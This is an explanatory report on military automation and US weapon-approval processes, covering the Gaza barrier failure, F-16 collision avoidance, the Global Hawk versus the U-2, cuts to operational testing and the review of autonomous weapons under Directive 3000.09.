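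The guns and cameras depended on the same communications links and a few control rooms, so they could fail together. An enemy cannot disable a hundred soldiers spread along a fence by destroying a few towers, although those soldiers can still lose a battle. An estimate of how many soldiers the barrier could replace should have included the risk of the whole system failing at once.

In February 2025 the Israeli army published the main findings of its own inquiry, which concluded that commanders had relied too heavily on the barrier and had not prepared for a large surprise attack. Fewer than 800 soldiers were defending the border that morning, while about 5,000 attackers crossed it in several waves. The inquiry put much of the blame on intelligence. Officers believed that Hamas did not want a major war, and when they obtained a version of its attack plan, they judged it unrealistic. Observers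 had also reported suspicious training near the fence. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers that reviewed the army's investigations criticised years of failures in intelligence, planning and command.

Deployments elsewhere also mattered. The army had large forces in the West Bank and had sent two more commando companies there from the Gaza area days before the attack. It might have moved them even without a barrier. The attack also came on a holiday, when many soldiers were at home.

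The intelligence error was probably the most important cause. With a correct warning, the army could have reinforced the border within hours, and many of the barrier's weaknesses would have mattered less. But troops at the fence are a safeguard against wrong intelligence, and the army had stationed fewer troops there because it trusted the machines, so each mistake made the other worse.

Lifetime personnel costs explain little of this, because many of the soldiers Israel could replace by automating a border post are low-paid conscripts, as in South Korea. The barrier let commanders use scarce troops elsewhere.

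### Automation that saves pilots

Automation can also outperform people. The US Air Force began installing an automatic ground collision avoidance system in F-16s in 2014 and later added it to the F-35. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot.

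The system helps most when a pilot has passed out in a hard turn or is concentrating on a target. By the early 2020s it had saved at least 11 pilots and ten F-16s. Training 11 replacement F-16 pilots would have cost about $75 million. Valuing each life at $10 million adds $110 million, and neither figure includes the aircraft. The pilots it saved had been about to crash, so the machine clearly did better than they did at this task.

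The task suits a machine because the ground does not move and the computer has an accurate map of it. A false alarm makes the aircraft climb when the pilot doesn't want it to, whereas one from Patriot can kill someone. The designers also had the computer wait until the last safe moment, so that it would rarely interrupt a pilot flying low on purpose.

The system also reverses Patriot's division of labour, in which a crew in automatic mode has to watch a computer for rare mistakes, a task people do badly. In the F-16, the pilot flies and the computer watches for the rare mistake, without getting tired or distracted. The Air Force cut no pilots' posts in exchange, and it did not use the system as a reason to shorten their training.

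## How testing and approval rules stop or pass a weak system

Patriot and the F-16's collision avoidance system both entered service through the US defence department's approval process, in which several bodies examine a weapon before troops use it. Most of these bodies can report that a weapon's performance falls short, but they cannot block it for that reason. The power to block a weapon belongs mainly to the officials buying it, their superiors and Congress.

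### From requirement to fielding

A programme normally starts with a written requirement that sets a minimum and a more ambitious goal for each important measure, such as range or hours between breakdowns. For many years a council of senior officers from all the services had to approve the requirements of large programmes, but Hegseth ended most of that role in August 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, describes the department's reforms as a shift in oversight from particular systems to broader issues, which leaves more of the detail to each service.

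Analysts then compare alternatives, which can include a crewed one. They advise, and the official in charge of the programme decides.

The services run operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, approves the test plans for important programmes and judges the results. By law, a major programme cannot enter full production until the tests are finished and the director has reported on them. The defence department may still buy the weapon even if the report is damning.

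These tests measure a machine against its requirement, not against the people it replaces. Suppose soldiers detect 90 percent of intruders and the Army requires a guard robot to detect 70 percent. A robot that detects 75 percent passes. The comparison of alternatives is the only routine step that would show that the robot is worse than the soldiers.

| Body | What it can block | What it can only report |
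| --- | --- | --- |
| Service that sets the requirement | A machine below the minimum, unless the service lowers the minimum | |
| Analysts who compare alternatives | Nothing | That a crewed option would be better or cheaper |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Full production of a major programme before tests are complete | That the weapon did badly |
| Reviewers of autonomous weapons | Development or fielding, unless a superior waives the review | |
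| GAO | Nothing | Costs, delays and risks |
| Congress | Money for any programme, or the retirement of a system | |

### The review of autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive covers weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

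Many of the machines relevant to the personnel-cost argument fall outside the review. It exempts weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attack under human supervision, such as Patriot and the close-in guns on warships. An unarmed driverless truck doesn't need the review either, even if it drives badly.

The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). In 2019 a spokesperson told the publication that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or every such weapon had received a waiver. Since the defence policy law for fiscal 2026, the department has had to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons and expected duration, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*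 in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The weapon may already be in use by the time Congress can object.

### Four ways through

In 2012 the joint council relaxed two of the F-35 fighter's key requirements. It allowed the Marine Corps version 600 feet to take off instead of 550, and it changed the assumptions used to calculate the Air Force version's range, which had been expected to fall a few miles short of the required 590 nautical miles. The range shortfall was around 1 percent, so changing the requirement may have been more sensible than redesigning the aircraft.

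The Navy allowed the V-22 Osprey, a crewed aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, into its 1999–2000 operational evaluation with waivers for several things it could not yet do, including flying in icing conditions. The test director still judged it unsuitable for service because it was unreliable. After two fatal crashes in 2000, the department put off full production until 2005.

**Purchase before testing ends.** The remotely piloted Predator was flying over Bosnia in 1995, years before its formal operational test. In October 2001 the test director reported that it was neither effective nor suitable, partly because it performed badly in poor weather. The Air Force had already bought dozens, and that same month it began flying armed Predators over Afghanistan. It knew about the aircraft's shortfall but used it anyway because commanders wanted an aircraft that could watch a target for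 most of a day.

The middle tier of acquisition lets programmes that aim to finish within five years skip some of the usual steps. The Army began using it in 2018 to develop augmented-reality goggles. In 2021, before the operational test, it signed a production contract worth up to about $22 billion. In the 2022 test, many soldiers got headaches, nausea and eye strain. The Army had the goggles redesigned and kept about 5,000 of the early sets, mainly for training.

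Only the Predator was uncrewed, and it did not reduce the Air Force's payroll. These cases show that each route exists, but not that anyone used one to cut personnel costs.

### Machines that did not get through

The process has also stopped uncrewed systems. The Army's Aquila, a remotely piloted drone for finding artillery targets, met all its requirements on only 7 of 105 test flights in the 1980s. The Army abandoned it soon afterwards.

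In 2015 the Marine Corps shelved a four-legged robot, the Legged Squad Support System, because it did its job badly. The robot could carry about 400 pounds and follow a patrol with some autonomy, but its engine was so loud that marines thought it would give away their position, and it was hard to repair in the field. Marines carry their own packs, so the robot would not have replaced anyone, and the Marine Corps had no salaries to save by fielding it.

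Price was a bigger problem for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, which an operator would have controlled remotely, with software doing some of the driving. When the Army dropped it in 2025, a senior general complained that a drone costing about $800 could destroy a vehicle costing about $3 million. The cost of a soldier hardly mattered because the Army was comparing the vehicle with a cheaper machine.

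Congress, by contrast, had passed a law in 2000 that set a goal for a third of operational ground combat vehicles to be uncrewed by 2015. In 2015, the share was close to zero. If the Army had been willing to accept weak machines to save on expensive crews, it could have used the law to justify fielding them at any time in those 15 years.

### Global Hawk against the U-2

The best evidence against the strong claim is the Air Force's attempt to give up the Global Hawk, a new uncrewed aircraft, and keep the U-2, an old crewed one. The Air Force had expected the Global Hawk to replace the U-2 at a lower cost. The Block 30 version carried cameras, radar and equipment for intercepting signals, much like the U-2.

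In May 2011 the Pentagon's test director reported that the Global Hawk Block 30 was not suitable for service. When the Air Force tried to keep it over an area almost continuously, it provided less than half the required coverage because important parts failed too often. The programme's costs had also risen so far that the law required the department either to cancel it or to certify, among other things, that no cheaper alternative would do. The department certified the programme in June and estimated that the Global Hawk would cost about $220 million a year less to run than the U-2.

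Seven months later, in January 2012, the department changed its mind and proposed to retire all 18 Block 30s and keep the U-2. It expected this to save $2.5 billion over five years. Carter, by then deputy defence secretary, said the Global Hawk had become too expensive for its role. Officials also considered the U-2's sensors at least as good as the Global Hawk's.

Officials estimated that the U-2 and the Global Hawk each cost roughly $32,000 per flying hour to run. (CBO's later estimates used a different method.) At equal cost, the break-even performance is 100 percent, so an hour of Global Hawk flying had to be worth as much as an hour of U-2 flying. The Air Force judged that it was worth less and chose the U-2, which carries a pilot.

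In the defence policy law for fiscal 2013, Congress made the Air Force keep its Global Hawk Block 30s through 2014, and lawmakers wanted it to buy three more. Supporters cited commanders' demand for surveillance and the department's own $220 million estimate. Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, also lobbied to save the aircraft.

By early 2014 the Air Force was flying its Global Hawks more, which spread the fixed costs over more hours and cut the cost to about $25,000 per hour. That lowered the break-even performance to 78 percent. The defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, now proposed to keep the Global Hawk and retire the U-2, a decision he described as "a close call". Congress blocked that retirement too. The Air Force retired the Block 30 Global Hawks in the early 2020s, while it was still flying U-2s.

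The Air Force responded to cost, turning against the machine when its cost advantage disappeared and back towards it when the advantage returned. But the cost it considered was that of running a whole aircraft, and pilots' pensions played no visible part in either decision. For two years Congress, not the Air Force, kept in service a machine that had done badly in its tests, for reasons that had little to do with personnel costs.

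### Fewer testers

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the operational test office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts the authorised civilian posts in each of the office's remaining areas:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
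| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |

These areas had 89 of the office's 126 posts in May 2025. Most of the other 37 were probably in the two directorates that Hegseth's order eliminated. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled, so the loss of people was somewhat smaller than the loss of posts. The total fell to 30 and had risen to 45 by January 2026. The land team, which is the most likely to oversee ground robots, recovered least.

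The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided it no longer needed to watch others. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. Staff told GAO they had to cover more programmes, including some in fields they did not know.

The office covers even less of the rapid route. As of February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The route falls outside the office's formal mandate, and the office's staff worried that the services could use it to avoid legally required tests. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but Military Times notes that GAO did not identify a case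 where this had happened.

Hegseth said the cuts would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. That is over $3 million for each of the 96 posts first cut, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere, presumably from the contractors whose support he also ended. The cuts link saving on people to fielding weak machines more directly than any pension charge does, because the department is saving on the people who would find the faults, whether or not the machine replaces a soldier.

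### New offices for uncrewed systems

While the test office shrank, the department created an office to buy drones faster. A memo of 29 June 2026 established a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems who answers to the deputy defence secretary. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office covers small drones, drone boats, ground robots, defences against drones and the software that guides swarms. It can decide whether a programme advances, tell the services to move money, and stop any system from reaching the field.

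That last power is stronger than any the test director has. But the department created the office to get machines into service quickly, so its head will be under pressure not to use that power. The office is exempt from hiring freezes and staff cuts. The services, not the office, control the largest programmes, such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine procurement and operations so that fighting units and engineers could adapt machines quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet. The department wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and a new command of this kind needs legislation. A memo of 30 November set a 7 January deadline for nominating a commander and added that, if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities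 as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to destroy a machine than the machine costs. The mission, as Vincent quotes it, does not include saving on soldiers' pay. The same memo set a target date of 4 December for directing the services on robotics career fields, which will give more people jobs working with the machines.

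### Rewriting Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the annual reviews as a way to keep up with advances in AI. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so it is unclear whether the review of autonomous weapons has become easier to pass.

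Some members of Congress want to put parts of the existing policy into law, which would stop the department from changing them alone. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would put some of the testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. A Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

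### Whether delay costs lives

Officials argue that slow approval is dangerous too. In November 2025 Hegseth said the department would take more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in using them, Military Times reported. In Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the Pentagon's chief spokesman says that adversaries together make millions of uncrewed systems a year. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). GAO agrees that the system is slow, having found that a new weapon takes 12 years on average to reach troops.

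Whether a test is worth the wait depends on four numbers. Counting only lives, it is worthwhile if:

chance of finding a deadly fault × deaths the fault would cause > deaths the weapon would prevent each month × months of delay

Suppose a defence against drones would prevent two deaths a month and the test takes six months. Waiting for the test would result in 12 deaths that the defence would have prevented. If the test has a 25 percent chance of finding a fault that would kill 20 people, it saves five lives on average, so the department should field the weapon at once. If the weapon is for a war that has not started, waiting causes no deaths unless the war starts before the test ends, and the test is worthwhile even if a fault is unlikely. The officials' argument is therefore much stronger for defences that troops under attack need now than for machines that the Air Force plans to keep in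 storage.

Critics reply that the harm from a rushed weapon can spread. Gallego (2026), an Arizona senator and Marine Corps veteran, warned Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Allies might then stop American forces from using their bases and airspace, which would give enemies a reason to manipulate the machines into causing such incidents. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts at the test office "reckless and damaging".

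The critics can also argue that testing often does not cause programme delays, since GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) attributes some of them to immature technology. GAO also recommends involving testers early, when faults are cheaper to fix. A service that cuts its testers may therefore save less time than it expects, because it will find the same faults later. The drone boats that collided and stalled in 2025 did so during trials, where such failures do less harm than in service.

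### The machines nobody hears about

The public record of these decisions is uneven. A machine that fails in service leaves accident investigations, audits and news reports. Big programmes that collapse are also well documented, and GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) found that the department's costliest weapons since 1990 had wasted billions and often delivered nothing usable. But an officer who turns down a proposal for a robot guard because they think it would miss too many intruders may leave no public trace of the decision.

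Press reports can lead people to badly overstate how often the armed forces accept weak machines, because rejections get less coverage than public failures. Suppose officials consider 100 weak machines and reject 90, but only two of the rejections make the news. Of the ten machines that enter service, eight fail publicly. Someone working from press reports would count eight acceptances and two rejections and conclude that the military accepts 80 percent of weak machines, when it accepts 10 percent.

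Secrecy and peace can bias the record in the other direction, because the department may classify evidence of a machine's faults, and without a war those faults may stay hidden. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department has also said little about its reviews under Directive 3000.09. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many autonomous weapons were approved, rejected or sent back for changes.

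The test director's annual reports were one of the few places where outsiders could read about a weapon's weaknesses before it entered service or was dropped. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed them from its public website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Their letter points out that the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version (U.S. Senate, 2026). The department called the removal "a proactive measure" for operational security, according to POGO, a watchdog group. POGO found in mid-August that the files were still online without links to them, and it published its own copies. These old reports will not help anyone judge the drones that the department is buying now.
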